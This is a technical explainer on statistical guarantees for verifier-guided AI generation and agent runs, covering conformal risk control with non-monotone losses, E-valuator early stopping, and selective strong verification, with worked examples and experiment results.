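The basic rule is often too cautious. If 40% of a generator's candidates are wrong at every round and α is 10%, the proof shows that the false discovery rate is at most 4%, because correct candidates add no errors. Hegazy and colleagues therefore multiply all the weights by a scale λ greater than 1, which divides every requirement by λ. The weights then add up to more than 1, so the proof no longer applies. They choose λ by replaying the rule on labelled runs that were not used for the e-values.

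For each run and each λ, the loss is the largest share of wrong candidates among those accepted at any time before the run stops. The developer wants the largest λ that keeps the expected loss at or below α, because a larger λ lets the system stop sooner.

A larger λ doesn't always produce a larger loss. For example, suppose a run has ten equal rounds with α = 0.10 and stops at its first acceptance. The candidate at round 2 is right and has an e-value of 20, while the candidate at round 5 is wrong and has an e-value of 60. The other e-values are close to zero.

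| Scale λ | Needed alone | Needed in a pair | What the rule accepts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | the wrong candidate at round 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 33 | 17 | both candidates at round 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 25 | 12.5 | both candidates at round 5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | the right candidate at round 2 | 0 |

At λ = 5, the run stops with a right answer before the generator produces the wrong one. The loss is therefore non-monotone, meaning it both rises and falls as λ grows.

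The standard method for choosing such a setting comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It picks the largest λ for which

(sum of the n logged losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 allows for the worst possible loss on the new run. The method keeps the expected loss at or below α if the loss never falls as λ grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. For example, suppose each run has a loss of 1 at almost every scale and 0 at a few scales chosen at random. If the list of scales is long enough, some scale will have a loss of 0 in all the logged runs by luck. The method may choose that scale, even though a new run will almost certainly have a loss of 1 there.

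They also give a simple repair: before calibrating, the developer replaces the loss at each λ with the highest loss at that λ or any smaller one. The resulting curve, called the envelope, never falls as λ increases. In the example, it would be 1 at every scale from 2 to 5, so a single bad scale would count against all the larger ones. Emmenegger and colleagues used the same repair for their threshold, but it made little difference because their losses rarely moved in the wrong direction.

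### Robust-core risk control

Hegazy and colleagues propose a less wasteful method, robust-core conformal risk control, which calibrates a set of scales instead of a single one. If the developer already knew the losses of the new run, the method would add scales to the set, starting from the largest, as long as each run's worst loss within the set, averaged over all n + 1 runs including the new one, was at most α. Every scale in the set would then be safe, because the new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 runs.

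The losses of the new run are unknown, so the method keeps only the scales that would enter the set whatever those losses turned out to be. These scales form the robust core, and the method uses the largest of them. If the core is empty, the system accepts nothing.

For a finite list of scales, the method reduces to a short calculation:

- Find the largest scale at which the n logged losses add up to at most (n + 1)α.
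- If they add up to at most (n + 1)α − 1, use that scale.
- Otherwise, accept nothing.

When the second condition holds, the chosen scale is the largest one at which all n + 1 losses, including the new run's unknown loss, add up to at most (n + 1)α. The chosen scale meets this limit even if the new run's loss is 1, and any larger scale exceeds it even without that loss. The choice therefore doesn't depend on which of the n + 1 runs is the new one, and the expected loss on the new run is at most α.

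With 100 logged runs and α = 0.10, the two limits are 10.1 and 9.1. Suppose the losses total 12 at λ = 5, 8 at λ = 4 and 15 at λ = 2. The method uses λ = 4 despite the high total at λ = 2, whereas the envelope would rule out every scale from 2 upwards. But if the total at λ = 4 were 9.5, which lies between the two limits, the method would accept nothing, even if the total at λ = 3 were only 5. Such near misses become less likely with more logged runs, because the totals grow while the gap between the limits stays at 1.

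Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, instead measures how much the chosen setting changes when one case is removed from the calibration data. The less it changes, the closer the guarantee comes to α. Hegazy and colleagues compared the three methods on artificial losses that rose on average but included random noise, using 100 to 3,000 calibration examples. All three kept the average loss within the limit. The robust core gave larger scales than the other two, and these approached the largest safe scale as the number of examples grew.

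### A verifier that drifts away from the truth

Hegazy and colleagues first tested the full procedure on a simulation in which the verifier becomes steadily more misleading. Ten points lie on a circle, and one of them is the hidden target. A candidate is a location in the plane, and it is correct if the target is the nearest of the ten points. The verifier at first gives extra credit to locations near the target, but over 50 rounds this credit gradually shifts to a neighboring point. In each round, the generator considers 12 random moves and favors those with higher scores, so it can end up near the wrong point while still scoring well.

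Each of the experiment's 20 repetitions used 100 runs to build the e-values, 500 to choose the scale and 350 to measure the error. Each run stopped at its first acceptance. With α = 0.10, the average share of wrong candidates was 8.2% with the robust core and 8.5% with the envelope. At higher values of α, the robust core came closer to the permitted error than the envelope did. Both stayed within the limit even though the meaning of a high score changed during the run, because the logged runs contained the same drift.

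The ceiling on the e-values helps explain why the unscaled rule's error was far below the permitted level. With 50 equal rounds and α = 0.10, a candidate accepted alone needs an e-value of 500, but with 100 logged runs no e-value can exceed 101. The rule can therefore accept only groups of at least five candidates, all with e-values close to the maximum. At λ = 16, the largest scale on the list, a single candidate needs an e-value of only about 31. Without a calibrated scale, a developer would need several hundred more logged runs to accept any candidate alone.

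### Protein design

The second experiment used motif scaffolding, a practical protein design problem. A motif is a short piece of a protein that has a fixed shape and often does a particular job. The generator has to design the rest of the protein, the scaffold, so that it holds the motif in that shape. Hegazy and colleagues used two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina, which propose three-dimensional backbones.

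In each of 30 rounds, the generator produces eight backbones. A second model, ProteinMPNN, generates eight amino-acid sequences for each backbone, and a fast structure predictor, ESMFold, predicts how each sequence will fold. The verifier scores all 64 results, and the one with the highest score becomes the round's candidate. In the next round, the generator makes four backbones by returning to a half-finished version of that candidate and completing it again, and makes the other four from scratch.

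The score is

S = pLDDT + 100 · pTM − 10 · (backbone error) − 5 · (scaffold error) − 20 · (motif error).

The first two terms measure ESMFold's confidence in the local details and in the overall fold. The errors are distances between the proposed and predicted shapes, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Hegazy and colleagues chose the weights by judgment and did not tune them to match the ground truth.

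The ground-truth check uses AlphaFold 3, a slower structure predictor. A candidate is correct if its motif error is at most 0.75 ångströms, its scaffold error at most 1.5, its pTM at least 0.80 and its pLDDT at least 85. If ESMFold's measurements were at these limits, with a backbone error of 1.5, the score would be 127.5. A candidate with a pLDDT of 90, a pTM of 0.90 and a motif error of 1.5 would also score 127.5, even though its motif error is twice the limit. High confidence can make up for a badly placed motif in the score, but not in the ground-truth check.

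For both generators, the best score so far rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Hegazy and colleagues collected 300 labelled runs for each generator and tested the rule on one run at a time. They used 199 of the other 299 runs to compute the e-values and 100 to choose the scale. The window included the current score and the previous one. They tried values of α from 0.05 to 0.20, and let the system stop after accepting 1, 5 or 10 designs.

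The share of wrong designs rose with α, as it should, and was similar whether the system stopped after 1, 5 or 10 designs. The system returned more designs when α or the stopping target was higher. A laboratory that wants to test ten designs could therefore request them all in one run without much increase in the error rate.

The 300 runs come from only ten motif tasks, each with 30 different pairs of scaffold lengths, so the log for every test run included 29 other runs on the same task. The experiment therefore shows that the rule works on new variants of familiar tasks, but it doesn't test the rule on unfamiliar motifs. The check also relies on AlphaFold 3's predictions, so a design that passes may still fail in the laboratory.

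Labelling also took a lot of computation, because AlphaFold 3 had to check the winner of each of the 30 rounds in all 300 runs, or 9,000 designs for each generator. That is worthwhile only if the developer goes on to use the same generator and verifier on many more tasks.

### Error per run and error per released answer

Hegazy and colleagues limit errors among accepted candidates, but the limit is an average over all runs, including those that accept nothing. Suppose the rule releases one answer in each of 200 runs out of 1,000, and 100 of those answers are wrong. The false discovery rate is 10%, but half the released answers are wrong. The more often a system abstains, the less its false discovery rate reflects the error rate among the answers users receive.

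Emmenegger and colleagues found a mild form of this effect when their system wrote short biographies. Its average error met the target, partly because abstentions counted as correct. But when it answered, its biographies were slightly more likely to contain errors than those from the method that deletes doubtful claims.

Angelopoulos shows how to limit the error among released answers directly. The method assigns a loss of 1 to each wrong release, 0 to each right release and α to each abstention. The average loss is at most α if and only if the share of released answers that are wrong is at most α. This loss is also non-monotone, because a stricter threshold can remove right answers and leave wrong ones. The guarantee therefore includes an allowance of about 2(1 − α)K/(n + 1), where K is the furthest the threshold moves in the ranking when any one case is removed from the data, averaged over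 possible calibration sets. With α = 0.10, 500 cases and K = 5, this adds 1.8 percentage points to the permitted error. Angelopoulos developed the method for systems that make one prediction per case, so a developer would have to reduce each run to one proposed answer with one confidence score to use it here.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of task. If 80% of runs are on easy tasks and have no errors, the false discovery rate on the other 20% could be 50% and the overall rate would still meet a 10% limit. The developer could calibrate separately on the hard tasks, but would need enough labelled runs on them.

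### When past runs stop being representative

The guarantee assumes that past and future runs come from the same distribution, so the generator, the verifier and the mix of tasks must stay the same. Hegazy and colleagues list this as a limitation, because in practice runs arrive over time and conditions change. For example, an update to the generator might introduce a convincing mistake that never appears in the log. The log must also contain complete runs. If an earlier system stopped at the first high score, its records would lack the later rounds of runs in which the verifier gave a high score early.

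Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, measured how well a predictor's calibration carries over from some coding agents to others. The predictor estimates, partway through a run, whether the agent will succeed. Cao trained it on some agents and tested it on others, using 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. The same trained predictor's calibration errors on two unseen agents typically differed by only 1.8 percentage points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures.

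There were two clear exceptions. The predictor was about 14 points too confident when it expected GPT-5-mini to succeed, and about 11 points too confident when it expected Claude Opus 4.6 to fail. Both errors remained after Cao corrected for the agents' different success rates and after Cao changed which agents the predictor had learned from. A developer who replaces the generator can't tell from the old log whether the new generator will be such an exception, so the safe course is to label a fresh set of complete runs.

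## Stopping an agent's run when its scores point to failure

A system can also use verifier scores to stop an agent's run early. An agent may take many steps before it answers, so stopping when the first few scores suggest that the answer will be wrong saves the remaining computation. E-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, is a method for deciding when to stop. Its null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer, so it accumulates evidence that the run will fail.

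E-valuator limits false alarms (false rejections), in which the system stops a run that would have succeeded. At most a share α of successful runs should ever trigger a stop, however many steps they take.

### Comparing failing and successful runs

After step t, the evidence is the density ratio

M_t = p₀(S₁, …, S_t) / p₁(S₁, …, S_t).

Here p₀ is the likelihood of this sequence of scores in runs that fail, and p₁ is its likelihood in runs that succeed. Suppose the verifier gives only high and low scores, and the first score is low in 60% of failing runs and 20% of successful ones. The ratio p₀/p₁ is then 0.6/0.2 = 3 after a low first score and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 after a high one.

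A verifier that gives the first step a low score often gives the second a low score for the same reason. If 50% of failing runs and 15% of successful ones begin with two low scores, the ratio after two is about 3.3, whereas it would be 9 if the scores were independent. Calculating the ratio from whole sequences of scores avoids counting the same evidence twice.

The exact ratio is a likelihood ratio with success as the null hypothesis, so it is an e-process.

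When the run is failing, this bet grows faster than any other fair bet against success, meaning that its logarithm has the highest average. Any other fair bet in effect replaces p₀ with a wrong distribution q, which lowers the average logarithm by a measure of the distance between p₀ and q that is never negative. For example, a bettor who thinks that 80% of scores in failing runs are low would multiply the total by 4 after a low score and by 0.25 after a high one. If the scores are independent and the true figure is 60%, the bettor's total typically grows by a factor of 1.32 per step, compared with 1.47 for the correct ratio. After six steps, the typical totals are about 5 and 10.

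The idea comes from Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Ramdas and Wang illustrate its efficiency with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. A test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 to keep both error rates at 5%, while a version of Wald's test needs about 140 on average. Wald's test can stop in favor of either hypothesis, but E-valuator stops a run early only when the scores point to failure.

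### One classifier for each step

Nobody knows p₀ and p₁, and estimating the probability of every possible score sequence would take far too much data. Sadhuka and colleagues use Bayes' rule to replace this task with an easier one, predicting from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If g_t is the predicted probability of success and π is the overall share of runs that succeed, then

M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t × π/(1 − π).

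Suppose 60% of runs succeed, and after step three this run's predicted chance of success is 20%. The odds of failure are then 4 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 0.6/0.4 removes the effect of the overall success rate and gives a ratio of 6, which reflects only the evidence from this run.

Each step has its own logistic regression classifier, which takes all the scores so far as input. The classifier is trained on past runs that reached that step, so the ratio also reflects the run's length. If half of all failing runs reach step eight but only a tenth of successful ones do, reaching step eight multiplies the ratio by 5, whatever the scores are. Run length is legitimate evidence, but measuring it doesn't require a verifier. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, warn that failing runs tend to be longer and that much reported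 success at detecting failure comes from such regularities. Sadhuka and colleagues did not compare E-valuator with a rule that only counts steps.

### Why estimation error spoils the usual threshold

If the exact ratio were known, Ville's inequality would allow the system to stop a run whenever M_t reached 1/α. Hegazy and colleagues point out that an estimated ratio may average more than 1 under the null hypothesis, so this threshold can fail when the ratio is estimated.

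Suppose the earlier verifier with high and low scores now gives a low first score in 50% of failing runs and 10% of successful ones, so the true ratio is 5. By chance, only 1 of the 50 successful runs in the developer's log starts with a low score, which makes the estimated ratio 0.50/0.02, or 25. At α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the system stops every run that starts with a low score, including 10% of the successful ones. That is twice the permitted rate after one step, and later steps could stop more successful runs.

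### A threshold from past successful runs

Sadhuka and colleagues fix this by setting the threshold from data. They randomly split the log in half, train the classifiers on one half, and calculate M_t at every step of the successful runs in the other half. They record only the highest value from each of these runs. A threshold stops a run if and only if the run's highest value exceeds it, so a threshold that few of these highest values exceed will stop few successful runs.

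Like other methods that calibrate on whole runs, this one allows the steps within a run to depend on one another. A poor estimate of the ratio makes the method worse at catching failures, but the limit on false alarms still holds as long as new runs come from the same distribution as the logged ones.

The threshold is the k-th lowest of n maxima, where k comes from the same binomial calculation that set OSVerify's threshold for proofs. The developer chooses a false-alarm rate α′ and a small probability δ that the log produces a threshold whose true false-alarm rate exceeds α′. Averaged over all possible logs, the false-alarm rate is then at most α′ + δ. For a 10% target, Sadhuka and colleagues use α′ = 0.09 and δ = 0.01.

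Even the highest maximum is too low a threshold if all n runs happen to fall below the level that only 9% of successful runs exceed. The chance of this is 0.91^n, which must be at most 0.01, so

n ≥ log(0.01) / log(0.91) = 48.8.

The developer therefore needs at least 49 successful runs to set the threshold. With fewer, Sadhuka and colleagues' software sets an infinite threshold, so it never stops a run. The table applies the same nine-to-one split to other targets.

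| Target false-alarm rate | α′ | δ | Successful runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 49 |
| 5% | 0.045 | 0.005 | 116 |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.001 | 765 |

Since the classifiers use the other half of the log, a 10% target requires about 98 successful runs in total. An agent that succeeds 57% of the time would need about 172 labelled runs to produce that many.

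The method is cautious. With 100 successful runs and a 10% target, it sets the threshold at the third-highest maximum, which new successful runs exceed only about 3% of the time on average. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a less strict rule that sets the threshold at the tenth-highest of 100 maxima and can work with as few as nine runs. This rule guarantees that new successful runs exceed the threshold at most 10% of the time averaged over possible logs, but not for the particular log a developer has.

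Robotics researchers already use thresholds of this kind. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) sets its threshold from the highest failure score in each successful run. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses the highest of 19 such scores for a 5% target. This keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% on average, but in 38% of cases (0.95^19) all 19 scores will be too low and the true rate will exceed 5%.

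### Results on six datasets

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six datasets. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems, HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several articles, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. The three agents were Aviary and OctoTools, which call software tools, and Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-using agents by writing a probability of success after each tool call, and a process reward model scored Claude Sonnet 4.

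These verifiers were weak. The chance that they scored a successful run above a failing one ranged from 59% on MMLU-Pro to 70% on MedQA, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest, repeating this for 50 random splits.

E-valuator's false-alarm rate stayed within the target on all six datasets. The table compares it with three other rules on HotpotQA at α = 0.4. The raw rule stops a run when its score falls below 0.4. Randomized Ville applies the 1/α threshold to the estimated density ratio, but lowers the threshold by a random factor at the last step to catch more failures. The last rule applies E-valuator's thresholding procedure to the verifier's scores instead of the ratio.

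| Rule | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier | 84% | 60% |
| Randomized Ville | 84% | 41% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores with a threshold from run maxima | 36% | 12% |

The raw verifier catches slightly more failures than E-valuator but stops almost twice as many good runs. Randomized Ville narrowly exceeds the limit here and also exceeded it on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The last rule meets the limit but misses most failures. It uses much less of its allowance for false alarms, so the gap between 36% and 78% overstates how much better the density ratio separates good runs from failing ones.

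E-valuator also stopped failing runs sooner than the other rules on most datasets. On MATH at α = 0.3, failing runs lasted 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 under the other rules. On AIME, however, thresholding the raw scores gave shorter failing runs.

Stopping earlier saves tokens but loses some right answers. On MATH, E-valuator cut token use to 84% of the original, and the agent's accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Stopping on raw scores, recalibrated scores, or raw scores with a threshold set from run maxima took more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy. But skipping 16% of the problems at random would also use about 84% of the tokens and get about 48% right, so E-valuator was only about one point better at this setting. Its best reported result was a clearer gain, with 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens on one dataset.

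The method needs little data and almost no computation. On MATH, 100 labelled runs gave noisier results, but a few hundred were enough. Replacing logistic regression with a support vector machine, another standard classifier, made little difference.

### Why recalibrated scores raised too many false alarms

Sadhuka and colleagues also recalibrated the verifier's scores with isotonic regression and stopped runs whose new score fell below α. This rule didn't keep the false-alarm rate (the share of successful runs that get stopped) below α, because calibration limits the share of low-scoring runs that succeed. If the scores are calibrated, fewer than 1% of runs scoring below 0.01 will succeed, but those few can be a large share of all successful runs.

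In their example, applied to 20,000 runs, a calibrated verifier gives 19,800 runs a score of 0.005, and 99 of these succeed. It gives the other 200 a score of 0.5, and 100 of these succeed. A rule that stops runs with scores below 0.01 stops 99 of the 199 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%. Almost all runs fail in this example, so the few successes in the low-scoring group make up about half of all successes.

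Checking after every step adds to the false alarms, since a successful run has to pass every check.

### Better signals from inside the agent

E-valuator can only be as informative as the scores it receives. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead predict failure from the agent model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. They check each run at each of the first six rounds and choose the thresholds jointly, so that a target share of successful runs passes every check. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs may together pass anywhere from 96% to 98%, depending on how many of the same runs they both stop.

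The method's best result was on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, it saved 60% of the generated tokens. Skipping runs at random to save as many tokens would keep only 40% of the successes. Signals from observable behavior, such as error messages and the model's token probabilities, were less useful than the model's activations. In one setting with a 95% target, these signals saved 10% of the tokens, while the activations saved 42%.

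The method has no formal guarantee unless the developer tests the final thresholds on fresh runs. To certify with 95% confidence that at least 99% of successful runs are allowed to finish, the developer needs at least 299 successful runs, even if the thresholds stop none of them. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and the experiments used only small models.

A simpler option, used in *BAGEN* (2026), is to stop a run when the model itself predicts that it can't finish the task. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs and lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.2 saved the most but also wrongly stopped the most runs, 6.6%. This method has no α to control the trade-off, so a developer has to measure it for each model.

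### The wrong answers that get through

E-valuator's guarantee protects right answers from being stopped. It sets no limit on how many wrong answers reach the user, and a rule that never stopped a run would satisfy the guarantee.

At the HotpotQA rates, the share of wrong answers among those E-valuator lets through depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. If 60 of 100 runs would succeed, it lets through about 41 right answers and 9 wrong ones, so 18% of those answers are wrong. If only 10 of 100 would succeed, it lets through about 7 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 74% are wrong.

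Because E-valuator limits false alarms only on average, it could also meet a 10% target while stopping every run that would have succeeded on the hardest tasks, if those runs make up a tenth of all the runs that would have succeeded.

### Swapping the hypotheses

Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer could swap the hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. The null hypothesis would then be that the run will end in a wrong answer, and the ratio would be p₁/p₀. The system would release an answer only if this ratio exceeded a threshold set from the maxima of past failing runs. With the same split as before, the system would release answers from at most 10% of failing runs on average.

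This takes at least 49 labelled failing runs for the threshold, and about as many again for the classifiers. Failing runs take longer to collect from a better agent. An agent that fails 10% of the time needs about 980 runs to produce 98 failures. The log must contain complete runs.

An agent that answers only at the end has nothing to release if the ratio crosses the threshold at step three, so the developer could use the ratio at the last step instead of the maximum. The last value is never higher than the maximum, so the threshold would be the same or lower. A run with a high ratio early but a low one at the end would no longer count as a success.

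If a generator writes a complete candidate at each attempt, the developer must first decide what counts as a failing run. One option is a run in which every candidate is wrong, which is how Cho and Sun defined infeasible tasks in their coding experiment. Cho and Sun's running total could then replace the density ratio, with a threshold based on the total's maxima on past infeasible tasks. If the generator often repeated a convincing mistake, those maxima would be high and the threshold would rise. In their experiment, only one of the 30 infeasible tasks reached a total of 5, so for a 10% target, Ding and colleagues' rule would have set the threshold below 5 instead of at 10. The developer would need a separate set of infeasible tasks to set the threshold, and the guarantee would still not cover wrong releases on feasible tasks.

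Like Cho and Sun's guarantee, the swapped one would not directly limit the share of released answers that are wrong.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, avoid the need for labelled runs by testing a different null hypothesis. Their system repeatedly asks a reasoning model for its current answer and measures how long that answer has stayed the same. The null hypothesis is that this measure of stability isn't tending to rise above its recent trend. The 1/α threshold limits false alarms about the trend without calibration data. On mathematics problems, releasing answers this way gave 57% accuracy with half the tokens of full-length reasoning, which gave 73%. A threshold calibrated on 50 problems using the same signal gave 54%. But the 1/α threshold doesn't limit how often the released answer is wrong. Stability rises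 each time an answer repeats, so repeating a wrong answer can trigger a release just as repeating a correct one would.

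## Using a cheap check with an expensive one behind it

When a verifier score is ambiguous, the system may be able to send the candidate to a stronger check that uses more resources, instead of accepting or rejecting it on the score alone. OSVerify's developers intend experts to read the proofs that the verifier passes. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out which candidates to send to the stronger check. Their verifier scores each candidate between 0 and 1. The strong check, which could be a person or a program with access to the answer, judges the candidate right or wrong, and they treat that verdict as the truth.

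### Why the best rule has two thresholds

Let one strong check cost 1, accepting a wrong candidate cost a, and rejecting a right one cost b. If the scores are calibrated, a candidate with score s is right with probability s, and the expected costs are

- 1 for calling the strong check,
- a(1 − s) for accepting without it,
- b·s for rejecting without it.

The best rule picks the action with the lowest expected loss for each score s. Accepting has a lower expected loss than checking when s is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting has a lower expected loss than checking when s is below 1/b. With a = 10 and b = 5, the system should accept above 0.9, reject below 0.2 and run the strong check in between. The upper threshold is Chow's rule with the loss from running a check in place of the penalty for abstaining.

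The middle region disappears if running a check adds more loss than it prevents. With a = b = 1.5, guessing has an expected loss of only 0.75 even at a score of 0.5, so a check is never worthwhile. The system then uses a single threshold at a/(a + b), here 0.5, to accept or reject candidates.

Kiyani and colleagues attach their penalties to error rates instead of individual errors. A penalty λ₁ on the share of wrong candidates accepted corresponds to a = λ₁/P(wrong), and a penalty λ₂ on the share of right candidates rejected corresponds to b = λ₂/P(right).

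### How often the system must call the strong check

The best rule's average loss is the average of min(1, a(1 − s), b·s) over all scores. Calibration makes the thresholds correct, but the spread of the scores determines how often a score falls between them. Kiyani and colleagues call a verifier sharp if its scores are often near 0 or 1.

Suppose half of all candidates are right, and a = 10 and b = 5 as before. A verifier that scores every candidate 0.5 is calibrated, but the system has to check every candidate, at a cost of 1 each. A sharper calibrated verifier might give 40% of candidates a score of 0.95, another 40% a score of 0.05, and the rest a score of 0.5. The system then checks only the 20% scored 0.5, and the average cost per candidate, including errors, falls to 0.5.

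Like Chow's rule, these thresholds can lead to bad decisions if the scores aren't calibrated. Repeated attempts undo calibration, so thresholds that work for single answers may not work for the candidates a loop produces.

### Thresholds that move after each check

Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed Selective Strong Verification (SSV), an algorithm that doesn't need calibrated scores and adjusts both thresholds as it runs. The developer chooses a target α for the share of wrong candidates accepted and a target β for the share of right candidates rejected. Only decisions made without the strong check can count as errors.

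SSV sends every candidate between the thresholds to the strong check. It also sends a small random share of the candidates that it would otherwise accept or reject, and follows the strong check's verdict on them. Let q be the chance that a candidate had of being checked, which is 1 in the middle region. If the check finds the candidate wrong, the acceptance threshold A changes by

η · (1[S > A] − α) / q,

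where η is a step size and 1[S > A] is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the check finds the candidate right, the rejection threshold R changes by η · (β − 1[S < R]) / q. SSV also prevents the thresholds from crossing.

For example, with α = 0.10, η = 0.01 and a 10% chance of a random check, a wrong candidate in the middle region lowers the acceptance threshold by 0.001, because the threshold was slightly stricter than necessary. A wrong candidate above the threshold raises the threshold by 0.09 if a random check catches the error. This happens one time in ten, so the average rise per such candidate is 0.009. The rises and falls balance when one wrong candidate in ten scores above the threshold, which is the target rate α.

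Without the random checks, the strong check would run only on candidates from the middle region, and each wrong one lowers the acceptance threshold. That threshold could never rise, even if most accepted answers were wrong. Similarly, the rejection threshold could never fall.

### A guarantee without assumptions about the tasks

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the false acceptance rate after any fixed number of candidates is at most α + Δ(N), where N is the number of wrong candidates so far and

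Δ(N) = (1 + 2η/q)/(ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ)/(Nq)) + log(4/δ)/(3Nq).

Here q is the smallest chance of a random check. The same bound holds for the false rejection rate, with β in place of α and the number of correct candidates in place of N.

The probability in SSV's guarantee comes only from its random choices of what to check. The guarantee therefore holds whatever order the tasks arrive in, even if the generator responds to earlier verdicts or repeats its mistakes, and even if the verifier is useless. Unlike methods calibrated on past runs, SSV doesn't need future runs to resemble past ones.

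It doesn't need this assumption because the acceptance threshold can't move far outside the range of the scores. When the threshold is above 1, no score exceeds it, so wrong candidates can only lower it, and when it is below 0, every score exceeds it, so they can only raise it. Over a long stream, the upward and downward moves must nearly cancel, which limits the share of wrong candidates above the threshold to about α. The first term of Δ allows for moves that haven't yet cancelled, and the other two allow for bad luck in the random checks.

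The allowance is large for short streams. The table uses the settings from the example and 95% confidence.

| Wrong candidates so far | Allowance Δ | Limit on false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 43 points | 53% |
| 10,000 | 11 points | 21% |
| 100,000 | 3 points | 13% |

If the generator is right 92% of the time, it takes about 125,000 candidates to produce 10,000 wrong ones. More random checks would reduce the allowance but use more resources.

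### What the average can hide

Even on a long stream, a low average error rate is weak evidence about any one answer. Suppose a useless verifier scores every candidate 0.5, and the system never rejects without a check. Once the acceptance threshold drops just below 0.5, SSV accepts every candidate except those it randomly selects for a strong check. With the settings above, it accepts nine wrong candidates on average before a random check finds one and raises the threshold to about 0.59. It then sends everything to the strong check until about 90 more wrong candidates have brought the threshold back down. The false acceptance rate is 9%, within the target, but all the errors come in bursts, during which users have almost no protection.

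Kiyani and colleagues note that SSV uses only the score, not the task or the answer. Its limit therefore allows errors to concentrate on one kind of task, as do the earlier guarantees that hold only on average.

The guarantee also applies to candidates, but users receive the results of whole runs. On tasks the generator can't solve, the share of runs that end in a wrong release can be well above α, as it can when a rule tests a new p-value at every attempt.

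### Savings on mathematics and Sudoku

Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV on MATH problems at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4o-mini wrote solutions one at a time, and DeepSeek-Chat scored them, until the system accepted one or reached its limit. The strong check was GPT-4o, which was given the correct answer. In the second experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4 × 4 Sudoku grids one digit at a time, and the strong check was a program that compared each move with the solution.

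Observed error rates were much closer to the targets than the theorem requires. With both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.4% across the two experiments. But the researchers used different step sizes and starting thresholds in different settings, and a developer would have to choose these for a new stream.

The Sudoku results show what the strong checks achieved.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
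|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, both targets 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| SSV, both targets 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| SSV, both targets 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| SSV, both targets 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% targets, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. Looser targets reduced strong checks further, but accuracy fell quickly because one wrong digit can make the rest of a puzzle unsolvable.

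On the hardest MATH problems, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while checking every solution reached 63.5% with 2.8. SSV saved proportionally more checks on easier problems, which needed fewer of them, because its verifier was more decisive and ranked solutions better there. The verifier's scores were on average 0.47 away from 0.5 at the easiest level (the maximum is 0.5) and 0.36 away at the hardest. It ranked a right solution above a wrong one in 88% of pairs at the easiest level and 74% at the hardest.

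### Choosing among several cheap verifiers

A developer may have several verifiers and not know which suits the incoming tasks. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends SSV to this case with an algorithm called OMVV. For each candidate, OMVV picks one verifier at random, favoring those that have performed well for the resources they use. Each verifier has its own two thresholds, which OMVV updates only when it uses that verifier and the strong check returns a verdict.

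OMVV judges verifier k by the loss

λ(s_k − g)² + (1 − λ)c_k,

where s_k is its score, g is 1 if the candidate is right and 0 if it is wrong, c_k is the verifier's price, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to price. The algorithm estimates this loss from the candidates it checks, then reduces each verifier's weight exponentially in its estimated loss. The score s_k combines the verifier's raw score with the share of the generator's other answers that agree with the candidate.

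The paper proves two bounds. The first extends SSV's limits on false acceptances and false rejections to the whole pool of verifiers. Its allowance is larger because each verifier learns only from its own share of the stream. With the settings in the earlier table and 10,000 wrong candidates split evenly between two verifiers, the limit on false acceptances rises from 21% to 27%.

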